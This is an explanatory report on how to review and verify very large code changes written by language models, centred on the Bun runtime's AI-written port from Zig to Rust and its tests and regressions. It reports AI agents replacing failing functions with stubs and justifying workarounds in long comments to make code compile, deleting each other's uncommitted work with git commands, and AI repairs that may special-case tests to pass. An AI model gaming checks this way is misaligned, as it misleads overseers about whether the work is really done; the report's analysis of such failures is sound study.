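# Reviewing and verifying very large code changes written by language models

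## Why a million-line change cannot be read line by line

In code review, someone other than the author examines a change to a program before it becomes part of the program. Michael Fagan of IBM formalized the practice in 1976 as a meeting where a group went through the code line by line. Most companies now use lighter forms that run through a web tool, but a person still reads the change. Language models can now write changes that are too large for this. In May 2026 Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside the browser, moved from the programming language Zig to Rust. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote the translation in eleven days. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) gives its size as 1,009,272 added lines. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun and ran the translation, works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.

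### What reviewers do, and what for

Programmers on a shared project usually edit their own copy of the code and then open a pull request, a proposal to merge their changes into the main copy. Reviewers look at a diff, a list of the lines the change adds and removes, and comment on particular lines. The author replies to the comments or changes the code, sometimes over several rounds. Once the reviewers are satisfied, someone merges the pull request, and everyone else's work then builds on it. Users usually get the new code later, when the project releases a new version.

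Bacchelli and Bird (2013), in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers at Microsoft. Their main motive for code review was finding defects. But when Bacchelli and Bird sorted 570 review comments by content, only a small share concerned defects, and those were mostly minor logic errors. Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues (2018), in *Modern Code Review*, found something similar at Google. They asked 44 engineers about a change that had just been reviewed. Two said the comments had identified a bug, but all 44 agreed that review at Google was valuable.

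Review is valuable partly because it spreads knowledge of the code. One of Google's first employees told Sadowski and colleagues that the company introduced review mainly to force developers to write code that others could understand, and that it also helped ensure that more than one person knew each piece. Review also makes specific people responsible for the code. Google assigns owners to each directory, and a change needs an owner's approval as well as a colleague's check that it is correct and comprehensible. The owner is supposed to consider, among other things, whether the team has the expertise to maintain the change. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) argues that AI agents can now serve every goal of review at lower cost, but even it keeps human approval for code where a named person must bear legal accountability.

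### The reading time

The usual figure of about 400 lines an hour comes from a study at Cisco Systems that ended in May 2006. For ten months, fifty developers reviewed every change to a teleconferencing product, covering 3.2 million lines in 2,500 reviews. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* recommends reading at most 200 to 400 lines at a time, going no faster than 400 to 500 lines an hour, and stopping after 60 to 90 minutes. The analysts concluded that anyone going faster than 1,000 lines an hour was probably not looking at the code at all. According to a passage that Conley quotes on a blog, reviewers who went faster than 450 lines an hour found fewer defects per thousand lines than average in 87% of cases.

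This is old evidence and not very clean. Easy code may both read quickly and contain few defects, which would produce the same pattern. The analysts also worked for Smart Bear, the company that sold Cisco the review tool. The conclusion for Bun survives a fairly large error in the rate, though:

1,009,272 lines ÷ 400 lines per hour ≈ 2,523 hours

Reading eight hours a day, or about 2,000 hours a working year, one person would need about fifteen months to read the whole change. Nobody reads code attentively for that long each day. With two 90-minute sittings a day, the job would take 841 working days, more than three years. Sadowski and colleagues found that Google's developers spent an average of 3.2 hours a week on review. At that pace, one reader would need fifteen years.

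The reading time depends on which lines are counted. In July 2026 Sumner put the Rust code at about 780,000 lines, which would take 1,950 hours to read at 400 lines an hour. A reviewer checking the translation also has to read the original Zig code, which came to 535,496 lines without comments and would add about 1,340 hours.

A large company could spare the hours for a full reading, since fifty developers at Cisco reviewed three times as much code in ten months. But its reviewers could not keep up with Claude, which at its peak wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, enough to occupy 195 people reading at 400 lines an hour. A full reading would also offset part of the labour saved, because it would have taken around two fifths of the labour needed to do the translation by hand, which Sumner estimates at about a year for three engineers.

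The tools do not allow for changes of this size either. GitHub, the code-hosting website, loads at most 20,000 lines of diff and 300 files for a pull request, according to its *repository limits*. Bun's diff has about 50 times that many lines, and *AI Porting*, from the German technology site heise, counted 2,188 changed files. Splitting the change into pieces would get around the limits, but reviewers would still have to read just as many lines. At Google's median of 24 lines per change, the Bun diff would make about 42,000 changes, roughly as many as Google's more than 25,000 developers committed in two working days at the time of the 2018 study.

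Google prefers small changes but makes exceptions for large deletions and for automated refactoring, in which a tool restructures code mechanically. The exception for refactoring is reasonable because the tool applies one rule everywhere, so a reviewer who has checked the rule and a few samples has checked most of the result. A language model, however, translates each file afresh and can get something wrong in one file that it got right in the previous one, so a sample is much weaker evidence about the rest.

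### Three substitutes for reading

In the same July 2026 article, Sumner asks how anyone can review a pull request that adds a million lines, and names three things that made the merge defensible: a large test suite that does not depend on the programming language, adversarial review, and "fixing the process that generates the code instead of hand-fixing the code".

The test suite can catch behaviour that differs from what a test expects, but only if a test exercises it. In adversarial review, a separate instance of the AI receives the change with instructions to assume that it is wrong and find out how. This can catch faults that are visible in the code but that no test triggers, such as memory that the program frees while another component still holds its address. Process repair means changing the instructions, tools or checks used to generate the code and then regenerating it. This can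 remove a mistake that the AI makes repeatedly, including copies that nobody has found yet.

Sumner still compared a lot of the Zig and Rust code side by side, and checked that the AI reviewers were catching discrepancies between the two. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them* similarly advises reviewers of AI-written changes of ordinary size to pick the most critical path through the code and follow it from input to output, since code can compile, pass every test and still be wrong. GitHub sells an automated reviewer, but recommends using it before human review, not as a replacement.

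### A date parser as an example

One small example can illustrate most of the vocabulary of this subject. Suppose a company has a date parser, a function that turns text into a date, written in C. An AI ports it to Rust, meaning it translates the code and is supposed to keep its behaviour the same. The original parser expects the day before the month. It places the two-digit years 69 to 99 in the twentieth century and 00 to 68 in the twenty-first. The AI overlooked that rule, so the new parser places every two-digit year in the twenty-first century. The AI also added a check for impossible dates, which the original parser doesn't have.

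| Input | Old parser (C) | Port (Rust) |
|---|---|---|
| 5/6/26 | 5 June 2026 | 5 June 2026 |
| 5/6/71 | 5 June 1971 | 5 June 2071 |
| 30/2/26 | 2 March 2026 | error |

If the new parser reads the year in 5/6/71 as 2071, a tester needs a source for the right answer to know that this is wrong. Testers call this source a test oracle. It can be a stored value, such as a programmer's record that 5/6/71 should give 5 June 1971, a written specification, or the old parser itself. An assertion is one check inside a test, for instance that the year is 1971.

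A conformance suite is a set of tests that checks only outward behaviour, so it can run on any implementation in any language. Here it would list texts and the dates the parser should produce from them. Tests that call the old parser's internal C functions would be useless after the port, because those functions would be gone. Bun's developers had written their tests in TypeScript, a language that Bun runs, so the same tests worked before and after its port. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in a post also titled *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, considers this a crucial factor in making the port possible.

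If the list contains only recent dates, the faulty port passes. Differential testing replaces the list with a script that generates, say, a million date strings, runs both parsers on each and reports every difference as a possible fault. The script would find a difference on 5/6/71 almost at once. It would also find one on 30/2/26, where the port arguably does better than the original. That still counts as a fault in a port, since other code may rely on the old behaviour.

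Hassnain (2026), in *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C*, applied this method to eleven research systems that use language models to translate C into Rust. The study treated the original C's behaviour as correct, so one of the defects it counts is a case where the Rust is right and the C is wrong. It excluded inputs that cause undefined behaviour in the C, because the language sets no requirements for what the program does then, and its output can't serve as a standard. All eleven systems had released faulty translations, with 160 defects in total. The systems' own checks had accepted 86 of the faulty translations, and for 81 of those, the released check had never compared the two programs on an input that exposes the fault.

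One of these translated programs is meant to compute hexagonal numbers. The C returns n(2n − 1), but the Rust returns n². They agree only for 0 and 1; for 3, the C returns 15 and the Rust returns 9. Testing many inputs is not enough if they are all of one kind. A compression program translated by a system called Syzygy reportedly passed a million random inputs, each at least ten characters long. The program fails on empty input. Hassnain's own tests also missed bugs, catching between 20% and 91% of those deliberately planted, depending on the system.

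An AI that ports code usually runs the tests as it works and repairs whatever fails, so a passing test is weaker evidence than it looks. If a test shows that 5/6/71 gives the wrong year, the AI might restore the general rule or add a special case for 71, and either repair would make the test pass. A held-out test is one that whoever wrote the code could not see or run while writing it, and a held-out test with 5/6/84 would expose the special case. Held-out tests are not yet common practice. Hassnain surveyed 34 code translators and found that 25 run inputs during repair, but only six of those 25 came with results on inputs that the repair had not used.

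Suppose the company has forty such parsers, one for each of its file formats, and the AI has made the century mistake in most of them. A programmer could correct the parsers by hand, one at a time. With process repair, the programmer writes the rule about two-digit years into the AI's instructions, adds a check for 1971, and has the AI port all forty again. Someone still has to notice the mistake first, and all the tests have to run again because the new versions may contain new mistakes.

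### Ports and new software

Much of this depends on the old parser being there. Anyone who can run the original program can find out what a port should do with almost any input, including inputs that nobody thought of when writing the tests. (Whether the company ever wanted 30 February to mean 2 March is a different matter, and the old program cannot settle it.)

New software has no original to compare it with, so somebody has to decide what each feature should do and write it down, and the tests cover only what that person thought of. If the same AI writes both the program and the tests, one misunderstanding can end up in both, and the tests will pass despite the mistake. Even when an original exists, the tests that come with a translation system can be weak. Hassnain describes a small text library for which the translation system ran 14 tests of its own instead of the project's. None called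 the function that appends a given number of characters to a text. The Rust version of that function ignored the number and appended everything, and it fails the project's own test.

Some projects fall in between. A new compiler or web browser can have public specifications, conformance suites and rival programs to check it against, even though it is not a translation of any single program.

The distinction also matters for the other purposes of review. Sumner chose a very literal translation, and says that anyone who understood the Zig code will understand the Rust code. If that is right, Bun's team kept most of its knowledge of the program without reading the diff. If the million lines are new AI-written code, nobody on the team knows an earlier version, and whoever approves the merge takes responsibility for a program that no person has read in full.

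## The Bun port: how the code was generated and how the process was repaired

Bun runs JavaScript, installs packages, runs tests and combines source files for the web. Sumner wrote the first version in Zig in a year, and Bun now has more than 22 million downloads a month. Anthropic owned both Bun and the model that ported it, and its programming agent, Claude Code, is built on Bun, so a bad port would have harmed one of Anthropic's own products. Most of the public account of the eleven days comes from Sumner, but the commit history is public and outsiders have examined it.

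### Why Bun left Zig

Bun mixes two ways of managing memory. JavaScript has a garbage collector, which frees memory once nothing refers to it, while in Zig the programmer frees memory by hand. Objects in Bun often pass between the two languages, and a programmer who loses track of one may free it too early, free it twice or never free it. Sumner lists thirteen bugs that the team fixed in the last Zig version, and most were of this kind.

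In Zig, programmers write the cleanup code at each place that needs it, and the compiler does not report missing cleanup. In Rust, a type can define its own cleanup code, which the compiler inserts wherever a value goes out of scope. The compiler also rejects ordinary Rust code that uses memory after freeing it. Bun's team already ran its tests with a memory-error detector on every commit and fuzzed Bun around the clock, feeding it huge numbers of generated inputs to provoke crashes. But those methods only find a bug after someone has written it.

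An internal Bun planning document classed 75 of 150 recently merged pull requests as dealing with faults that Rust prevents: 50 cases of missing cleanup when an operation fails, 19 uses of memory that was no longer valid, and 6 involving uninitialised or mislabelled data. *Lessons learned*, a page by the GitHub user michaellady (2026), reproduces the document together with other internal files that Bun's team deleted just before the merge. The page's long commentary, which michaellady compiled with AI agents, is less dependable than the copies.

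Before the port, Sumner planned to stay with Zig and enforce ownership through a style guide and home-made pointer types. He did not want to do this, because the result would be more awkward than Rust and guarantee less. Rewriting Bun in Rust by hand would have stopped other work on it for a year. So he decided to spend a week testing whether a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's new model, could do the rewrite.

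### The porting guide and the ownership table

The planning document proposed a gradual replacement. Zig and Rust code would be in the same program, and each class would switch to Rust only after its Rust version had passed the tests, a comparison with the Zig version and a speed check with a 2% limit. Reviewers would have received many small changes, each with a working original to compare it with. Sumner instead translated everything at once. A gradual port needs temporary code to connect the two languages, and he had found that translating everything at once worked better when he ported code by hand.

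Before Claude wrote any Rust, Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust. Claude turned the discussion into a guide called PORTING.md. The guide had 576 lines when Sumner first committed it, according to Doolpa's *Bun Begins AI-Assisted Port from Zig to Rust* (2026). It apparently grew during the port, since michaellady counted 756 lines.

Much of the guide lists Zig constructs and their Rust equivalents. For example, a line of Zig that cleans up an object at the end of a function usually disappears, because the Rust type does its own cleanup. File names and source code stay as raw bytes, since converting them to Rust's text type would reject some valid file names. The guide also required Claude to keep the original function names (adapted to Rust's spelling), field order and control flow, so that a reader could compare the two versions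 side by side. Where Claude was unsure, it had to leave a comment marked TODO(port) instead of guessing. Each file had to end with a short status trailer giving the source file, a confidence rating, the number of open TODOs and any notes.

PORTING.md covers patterns that a translator can recognise within one file. Memory ownership is harder because a Zig pointer does not show which code must free the memory it points to, and the answer may be in a file that the translating agent never opens. If two agents translate different files that use the same object, both could decide that their own file frees it, causing a double free, or that the other file does, causing a leak.

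Sumner therefore had Claude trace every pointer stored in a data structure through the whole codebase before the translation began. For each one, an agent proposed who owns the memory and two others reviewed the proposal. The results went into LIFETIMES.tsv, a table of 2,253 rows by michaellady's count. Each row names the file, structure and field, then gives an ownership class, the Rust type to use and the evidence. The guide has about ten classes, of which these five show the range:

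| Class | Rust type | Who frees the memory |
|---|---|---|
| OWNED | `Box<T>` | The structure that holds the pointer |
| SHARED | `Rc<T>` or `Arc<T>` | Whichever holder lets go last |
| BORROW_PARAM | `&'a T` | Another part of the program; the compiler checks that the memory lasts long enough |
| BACKREF | raw pointer | Another part of the program; the compiler checks nothing |
| UNKNOWN | raw pointer that may be empty, plus a TODO | Undecided |

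The translating agents had to copy the Rust type from the table even when their own guess differed. This made the decisions consistent but not necessarily right, and an error in one row would affect every agent that used it. For the raw-pointer classes, the port also gained little of the protection that Rust was chosen to provide.

Sumner read both files himself and ran a round of adversarial review to remove conflicts between them. At least one conflict survived or appeared later, over tagged pointers, which store a type label in the unused bits of an address. One row of the guide's table on pointers requires Claude to replace them with two separate fields, while another a few rows down requires it always to keep the packed form.

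The next step was a trial on 3 of the 1,448 Zig files. One Claude translated each file, two others checked it against the original and the guide, and a fourth applied their corrections. The trial tested the guide with little effort, but it could not show the effects of dozens of agents sharing a machine, which caused the first problem.

### From drafts to a running program

Sumner ran the port through about 50 workflows, which are scripted loops in Claude Code that hand out tasks, collect reviews and apply the corrections. As in the trial, most used one Claude to write, two to review and one to fix. At the peak, sixteen of these groups, or 64 Claudes, ran at once. Sumner spent most of the eleven days reading their output and asking Claude to change the loop when he saw a problem.

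About two minutes into the full translation, the Claude agents began moving and deleting each other's work because they shared a folder. One ran `git stash`, which sets aside all uncommitted changes in a folder. Another ran the command that brings them back, and then an agent ran `git reset --hard`, which throws uncommitted changes away. Each command is harmless when one programmer works alone. Git can give each agent its own working copy, called a worktree, but Bun's repository is so big that 64 copies would have filled the disk. Sumner instead had the workflow's instructions changed to ban slow commands, including Rust's build tool, and every git command except committing a specific file. The translation then worked, but too slowly, so he split it across four worktrees with 16 Claudes in each.

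This stopped the collisions that Sumner had seen. The workflows still had to move changes between the four worktrees, and michaellady reports that they did so with a git setting that resolves every conflict in favour of the agent fetching the changes. That setting can silently drop another agent's edit, and there is no record of whether it did.

Sumner's chart of the commits shows about 758,000 lines of first drafts added between 7 a.m. and 4 p.m. Pacific time on 4 May. None of this code worked yet, and the guide did not require it to compile, partly because most files depend on others that Claude had not yet translated. A commenter in the forum thread *Bun (the js runtime) is being vibe-ported from zig to rust* expected the port to produce a huge amount of code that nobody could trust. The same commenter searched the drafts for Claude's confidence ratings and found 1,279, about 80% of them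 "medium", which in the guide means that the logic is right but types and imports still need fixing.

Bun's Zig code had compiled as a single unit. Sumner wanted to split the Rust version into about 100 crates, which are separate compilation units, so that it would compile faster. Crates cannot have circular dependencies, but Bun's code did. Sumner had tried to remove them just before the port, but not thoroughly enough. He used two workflows to remove the rest instead of starting again. The first worked out and recorded where the offending code should go, and the second moved it. The compiler could then report about 16,000 errors that the circular dependencies had hidden.

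Those errors became the work queue. For each crate, the workflow ran `cargo check`, which checks Rust code without building the program, and saved the errors to a file, grouped by source file. The Claudes then fixed them without running the compiler themselves. An error message gives an agent the location of a specific problem, and the number of remaining errors measures progress. According to Gergely, in *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, this stage ran from midnight to 11:30 a.m., mostly while Bun's team slept. Sumner's chart dates it to 6 May and shows 1,610 commits.

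When told to get all the crates to compile, Claude began replacing functions that had errors with stubs, which are empty stand-ins that a compiler accepts as long as their types are right. It also wrote suspiciously long comments to explain its workarounds. Sumner added a rule for the reviewers that if a workaround needs a paragraph of justification, the code is wrong and needs fixing. By his account, both habits stopped within a few hours.

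A reviewer can apply this rule without understanding the workaround, because a long comment is easy to see, but a Claude that left out the comment could evade the rule. The copy of PORTING.md is stricter. It bans stubs, a Rust setting that makes the compiler skip a piece of code, and "blocked_on" deferrals. Since michaellady found the "blocked_on" label in the port's mechanism for postponing functions, the ban on these deferrals was probably added after Claude had already used them.

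Once the crates passed `cargo check`, the next goal was to run `bun --version`, about the simplest thing Bun can do. At first the crates would not link into one program, and when they did, the program crashed on startup. Another workflow ran basic checks, called smoke tests, on Bun's subcommands, saved the error trace of each crash, and had the usual group of four fix the crash. Once Bun could run a test file, work began on the real test suite, in rounds of about 100 randomly chosen files.

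**Tests that exhausted the machine.** Some of Bun's tests use up every available network connection, write gigabytes to disk or start about 10,000 processes. Several groups of agents were testing on one machine, so these tests interfered with everything else running on it. Sumner writes that the tests needed stronger isolation than a request to the agents, so he ran them under Linux controls that cap memory and processor use and keep each group's processes apart. Agents could not forget or misread these limits, but the limits did not cover disk space, and the machine still filled its disk and crashed several times.

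The last stage was continuous integration (CI), in which servers build a program and run its tests on every proposed change. Bun's CI covers six combinations of operating system and processor, and a workflow kept fixing failures on each until the whole suite passed. Meanwhile, other workflows removed duplicate code and tidied up. Sumner checked that the tests were really running, tried some commands himself and merged the port on 14 May, but did not yet release it to users.

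*Anthropic RUSTed the BUN*, an outside analysis of the commit history, tries to separate Sumner's work from Claude's by the time zone that git stores with each commit. It finds 6,667 commits in universal time, which it attributes to Claude's servers, and 88 in Pacific time, which it attributes to Sumner's computer. This measure is rough because Claude can also run on a laptop. The analysis also appears to be wrong in listing 113 Zig files as still untranslated. The largest ones share a name with their folder, and the guide required Claude to give the Rust versions a different name.

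### Cost

The port cost about $165,000 up to the merge, at the prices Anthropic charges outside customers. Providers charge by the token, which is a word or piece of a word. The Claudes produced 690 million tokens and read about 78 billion, more than a hundred for each one they wrote. Of the tokens they read, 72 billion were charged at a lower rate because the system had recently processed the same text.

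Claude produced about 680 output tokens for each line in the final diff, while a line of code is only about ten tokens long. Most of the output must therefore have been reasoning, reviews and code that Claude later replaced. Reading the original code and checking the result evidently used far more tokens than writing the translation.

Gergely points out that Anthropic's own cost was lower, because it sells tokens at a profit, and compares the list price with one year's base salary for an engineer at a mid-tier American company. The list price leaves out Sumner's time and all the work after the merge. Gergely says repeating the port elsewhere would require a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, an extremely robust test suite, and a willingness to spend a lot without knowing how well it will work.

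### What a changed rule can reach

All the agents worked from the same few instructions, so changing an instruction affected all of them from then on. Fixing a stub by hand would have repaired only one function, and another agent might have written a new stub a moment later.

Sumner usually stopped the loop, changed it and let it continue rather than regenerating all the code, and he used later workflows to clean up the existing code. This took much less work than redoing 1,448 files, and it avoided new mistakes in files that had come out well. But a better rule did not by itself improve code that Claude had already written.

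One repair from the middle of the port shows the method's strengths and limits. In Rust, a function can take an exclusive reference to an object, which means nothing else may access the object while that reference is in use. The compiler relies on this rule, so it may read a value once and keep using its copy. Under PORTING.md, methods that JavaScript code can call took exclusive references. But in Bun, such a method may itself run JavaScript that calls back into the same object and changes it. The method can then continue with an outdated value.

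An audit during the port found 23 places where the compiled program did this. In one, a function was supposed to wait until a condition was met, but it checked the condition once and then looped forever. The planning document had a correct warning against exclusive references in this situation, but the translating agents followed a guide that contained the opposite rule.

Bun uses a script to generate the code that connects JavaScript classes to their Rust methods. The repair changed the script's default from an exclusive reference to a shared one, which allows other references to the same object to exist at the same time. This changed the connecting code for every class that had not opted out. Workflows also patched individual methods. michaellady checked some methods in the merged code and reports that one, `handle_reading`, still had its exclusive reference. The script does not generate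 the calls to `handle_reading`, so the new default did not affect it, and it was missed when three closely related methods were patched.

A rule in the guide can also spread a fault, even when an agent follows it perfectly. The guide translated `assert`, a Zig check that some condition holds, as Rust's `debug_assert!`. The two look alike, but Rust removes the whole check from release builds, including any work done inside it. In at least one place Bun was doing real work inside the check, and after the port a feature that updates web pages during development broke in some projects. Sumner counts this among the port's regressions, things that worked before a change but not after it.

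Changing the rules is often not worth it for rare faults, because someone has to see a fault a few times before recognising a pattern. Sumner describes, for example, a crash on text with an odd number of bytes, which came from replacing a Zig helper function with a slightly stricter Rust one. The repair was a one-line change.

To keep the translation faithful, an old rule in the guide allowed unsafe blocks wherever the Zig code had been unsafe. An unsafe block is a marked section of Rust code in which the programmer, not the compiler, is responsible for memory safety. A week after the merge, Bun's AI-generated *Rust codebase audit* (2026) counted 13,365 unsafe blocks and concluded that most could be removed. In July, Sumner still put the number at about 13,000. Some will always remain because Bun depends on libraries written in C and C++.

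Unenforced rules are a further weakness, although the best-known evidence for this from Bun is unreliable. michaellady reports that the status trailer, which the guide required in every file, survived in only 1 of 1,448 files, and concludes that the convention lapsed because no check looked for it. But michaellady searched for "PORT STATUS:" with a colon, and the guide's template, reproduced on the same page, has no colon after those words, so the search would have missed a trailer copied exactly from the template. The 1,279 confidence ratings in the early drafts suggest that Claude followed the rule widely at first, and nobody has established how many trailers were left at the merge.

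(There are other reasons for caution with the commentary. michaellady had to withdraw an earlier claim that the change to the generating script never happened, and dates one security fix to eight days after the merge in a text last edited two days after it.)

A comparison between two other rules is more convincing. michaellady counted one remaining stub in the merged code but 3,376 comments marked TODO(port), and this time the search term matches the guide's wording. Reviewers were told to reject stubs, and a typical stub crashes any test that reaches it. Comments don't affect tests, and the workflows could finish with thousands of them still in place, though many may be harmless.

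At least one unfinished item, however, reached users. Bun stores long file names in blocks of memory, and Claude had set the block size to a placeholder of 64, with a comment that a later phase would supply the real value, but no later phase did. This lowered the limit on stored names from 8.4 million to 270,272, and real projects exceeded it.

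## The Bun port: what a million passing assertions showed and missed

Bun's complete test suite had passed on all six platforms, but the placeholder block size and other faults still reached users. The suite is the first reason Sumner gives for merging a million lines that nobody had read in full. How much it justified the merge depends on what the tests check and what kinds of fault they can miss.

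### The suite and the way to a clean run

A test in Bun's suite is a short TypeScript program that uses a feature of Bun and checks the results with calls to `expect()`. Each call is one assertion. Many tests check small things, such as the output of a parser, but some are demanding. One starts the development server of Next.js, a web framework, and checks 100 times that the server picks up a change.

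Sumner gives the size of the suite on three of the six platforms:

| Platform | Assertions | Tests | Test files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debian 13, x64 | 1,386,826 | 60,624 | 4,174 |
| macOS 14, Arm | 1,259,953 | 58,850 | 4,175 |
| Windows 2019, x64 | 1,007,544 | 57,337 | 4,173 |

The assertion figures include every executed call, so an `expect()` inside a loop that runs 1,000 times counts as 1,000 assertions. Debian averages about 23 assertions per test, but they are probably spread very unevenly. Windows ran only 5% fewer tests than Debian but 27% fewer assertions, which would make sense if a small number of tests with long loops account for much of the total.

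When the Rust version first went through CI, 972 test files failed, nearly a quarter of the total. Two days later the number was down to 23. Linux passed completely a day and a half after that, and Windows was the last platform to pass. The early failures are a point in the suite's favour, because tests that a port still full of mistakes could pass would be too weak to be useful.

The last build before the merge passed on all six platforms. It was time-stamped 12:23 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, and Sumner merged the port within the hour, according to the merge time michaellady gives. Sumner's chart of the builds shows that results near the end were less steady than the summary suggests. At least three earlier builds had also passed on every platform, but in each of the four test runs just before the final one, all six platforms had at least one failure.

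The chart doesn't show whether new changes had broken something or whether some tests were flaky, meaning they can pass or fail on the same code. Some of the port's branches had names like "flaky-stabilize", so flaky tests probably played a part. This makes the final run slightly weaker evidence, because if a team reruns the tests until they all pass and then merges, an intermittent fault has a fair chance of being merged too.

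### Changes to the tests

Passing tests prove less if whoever writes the code can also edit the tests. Around the time of the merge, a Hacker News commenter, xiphias2, looked at some of the commits and concluded that the port was getting tests to pass by changing them. Sumner denied this in the same thread. He wrote that the merge changed 28 test files, adding 1,312 lines and removing 141, and that it didn't delete any test files, disable any existing tests or remove any assertions from them.

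Most of the added lines were new tests. Five of these tests start out disabled because they record known bugs in the port that no earlier test covered. The claim of "0 tests skipped or deleted" in Sumner's article is therefore accurate for the tests that existed before the port, but his team merged the port knowing it had bugs that those tests could not detect.

michaellady gives a less tidy picture, based on three commits from the last 48 hours before the merge. One reverted what its title calls "non-additive test changes", which are edits to existing tests as opposed to new tests. Another switched a test and a group of stress tests back on, so somebody must have switched them off earlier. The third changed the limits in some tests of deeply nested input. michaellady takes this as a sign that the port adjusted the suite to the new code instead of holding the new code to the suite.

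Both accounts can be right. Sumner compares the tests before and after the port, while michaellady describes what happened in between. The before-and-after comparison is the relevant one for the merged code, because the final build had to pass the final tests, which differed from the originals in fewer than 1% of the files.

Some of the differences also look worse than they are. One critic in the thread linked to an edit that adds a short pause to a test, implying that the pause hid a fault. Others replied that the test's title mentions a wait of a few milliseconds and that the commit was labeled a revert, so the pause was probably part of the original test.

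The change to the nested-input tests is a good example of a legitimate edit. One of these tests gives Bun's parser for TOML, a configuration file format, 25,000 tables nested inside each other. It passes if the parser reports an error instead of crashing. The parser calls itself once for each level, and each call uses some of the stack, a limited area of memory. In the Zig version, the stack ran out before the parser reached the innermost table, so the parser reported the error.

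The Rust compiler marks where a function stops using a variable, so the optimiser can reuse the variable's space. This made each call smaller, so the Rust parser got through all 25,000 levels and returned the right result. The test failed because it expected an error.

Sumner's team raised the nesting depth from 25,000 levels to 200,000. The old number had only reflected how much stack the Zig version used. On Windows, where the stack is 18 MB, 25,000 levels overflow it only if each takes more than about 720 bytes, while 200,000 levels overflow it at about 90 bytes each. michaellady writes that the port lowered these limits, but that cannot be right, since smaller calls need deeper nesting to fill the same stack. The test still checks that the parser fails cleanly when memory runs out.

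The edits to the tests total 1,453 lines. At 400 lines an hour, a person could read them in under four hours, so they were one of the few parts of the change that a human reviewer could have covered completely. xiphias2 suggested putting changes to tests into a separate pull request first, which would have taken little effort and settled the argument. Instead, the edits were mixed in with more than 2,000 other files, and another commenter who wanted to check them could not get GitHub to load the diff.

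### Four regressions and why no test failed

By 8 July, Sumner knew of 19 regressions, and his team had fixed all of them. The true number is probably higher, because most users did not have the Rust version yet. Its first stable release came out on 20 August (jarred, ciro and colleagues, *Bun 1.4*, 2026).

Sumner writes that most of the regressions came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. He shows the code for four of them, simplified here. He does not explain why the tests missed them, but the conditions that trigger each fault usually suggest a reason.

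The faulty `debug_assert!` broke hot reloading, the updating of pages during development:

```
// Zig: insertStale runs in every build
assert(graph.insertStale(file) == expected);

// Rust: a release build leaves out the whole line
debug_assert!(graph.insert_stale(file) == expected);
```

Release builds skipped adding a file to the graph Bun uses to track which parts of a page need updating, because the call that adds it was inside the check.

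Debug builds still made the call, so no test run on them could have found the fault. To find it in a release build, a test would have needed a project that uses React and has HTML routes, and a hot-reloaded file that becomes invalid at the right moment. Apparently no test combined all of these. A safe translation makes the call on its own line, stores the result and then checks it.

The crash on odd-length text came from this call:

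```
// stops the program if buf has an odd number of bytes
cast_slice(buf)

// after the repair: leaves out a last odd byte
cast_slice(&buf[..buf.len() & !1])
```

UTF-16, a standard text encoding, uses two-byte units. Bun's Zig helper divided the number of bytes by two and ignored any byte left over. The Rust function that replaced it stops with an error if a byte is left over. Bun therefore crashed when a program requested the text of data that began with the UTF-16 marker followed by an odd number of bytes. The fix clears the last bit of the length, which lowers an odd length by one and leaves an even length unchanged.

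Valid UTF-16 text always has an even number of bytes, so tests that use valid text files will never trigger this, however many files there are. It takes a damaged file, such as an incomplete download. The Zig code handled that case without special effort from its developers, which may be why nobody had thought to test it.

The placeholder block size is an example of a problem of scale. Bun's module resolver, which finds the file behind each import, stores a copy of every long file name it processes. Once the main list is full, it puts further names into extra blocks.

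```
// Zig: a quarter of the main list, or 2048 names per block
// Rust: a stand-in until a later phase
const BSS_OVERFLOW_BLOCK_SIZE: usize = 64;
```

If a block of 2,048 is a quarter of the main list, the list holds 8,192 names. Sumner's limits then fit a table with room for 4,095 usable blocks:

Zig: 8,192 + 4,095 × 2,048 = 8,394,752 names

Rust: 8,192 + 4,095 × 64 = 270,272 names

The Zig version also had a bug that let the code go one place past the end of this table. The table had room for 8.4 million names, so in practice projects didn't fill it. The port copied the bug, and the smaller blocks made the table small enough for real projects to fill. When that happened, Rust stopped the program, because its release builds check that an index lies inside the table. The Zig builds for macOS and Linux left out such checks and would have written past the end of the table, which is worse.

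About three weeks after the merge, a daily digest of Bun's changes, *Bun fixes DNS, fetch, Windows paths, and GC safety* (2026), listed what is probably the repair. According to the digest, programs that look up very many modules could trigger the crash. A test that triggers it this way would need more than 270,272 long file names, and few developers would put that into a suite that runs on every change. Someone searching the code for work left to a later phase might have found the placeholder more easily, since the comment above it described what it was.

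The fourth regression put a stray letter on the screen. Bun's `pretty` function replaces markers such as `<r>`, which resets the text colour, with terminal escape codes.

```
// Zig: replaces markers in the template, then inserts the link
pretty("<r>{f}<r>", .{link});

// first Rust version: inserts the link, then replaces markers
pretty(format_args!("<r>{}<r>", link));
```

In Zig, the template is a `comptime` parameter, so the compiler can process the markers before the program runs. Ordinary Rust functions have no such parameters, so the Rust version assembled the whole text and then searched all of it for markers. The command `bun update -i` prints package names as clickable links, and the code for a link ends with a backslash. That backslash was now right before the closing `<r>`. The function removed the backslash and printed the r as a letter, so the package oxfmt appeared as "oxfmtr".

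The fix was to use a macro, which the compiler expands while it builds the program, so the template could be processed at that point, as it had been in Zig. According to AkitaOnRails' *The Bun in Rust Response Andrew Kelly Should Have Written* (2026), a blog post whose technical analysis was written by two AI models, the fault only reached the canary, the build for volunteers. The post describes the original behaviour as a structural guarantee of the Zig code. Inserted text could not interfere with the markers in the Zig version, which helps explain why there was no test for it. A test would also have had to run an interactive command and check the exact characters it sends to a terminal with links switched on.

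Developers tend to add tests where a program has failed before or where they expect trouble, so Bun's tests reflect years of experience with the weak points of the Zig version. The port had weak points of its own, some of them in places where the old language or the old helper functions had quietly prevented problems. Going by its title, one repair from the two days after the merge restored a step that the port had left out, in which Bun extracts the libraries embedded in a Bun program before loading them. michaellady attributes that bug to a gap in the tests.

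Liu (2026) argues more broadly that a passing suite does not check error handling, boundary conditions under stress or whether data stays consistent when several things happen at once. This goes too far for Bun, whose suite includes stress tests and many tests for memory leaks. But those tests cover only the loads and sequences of events that somebody chose to test.
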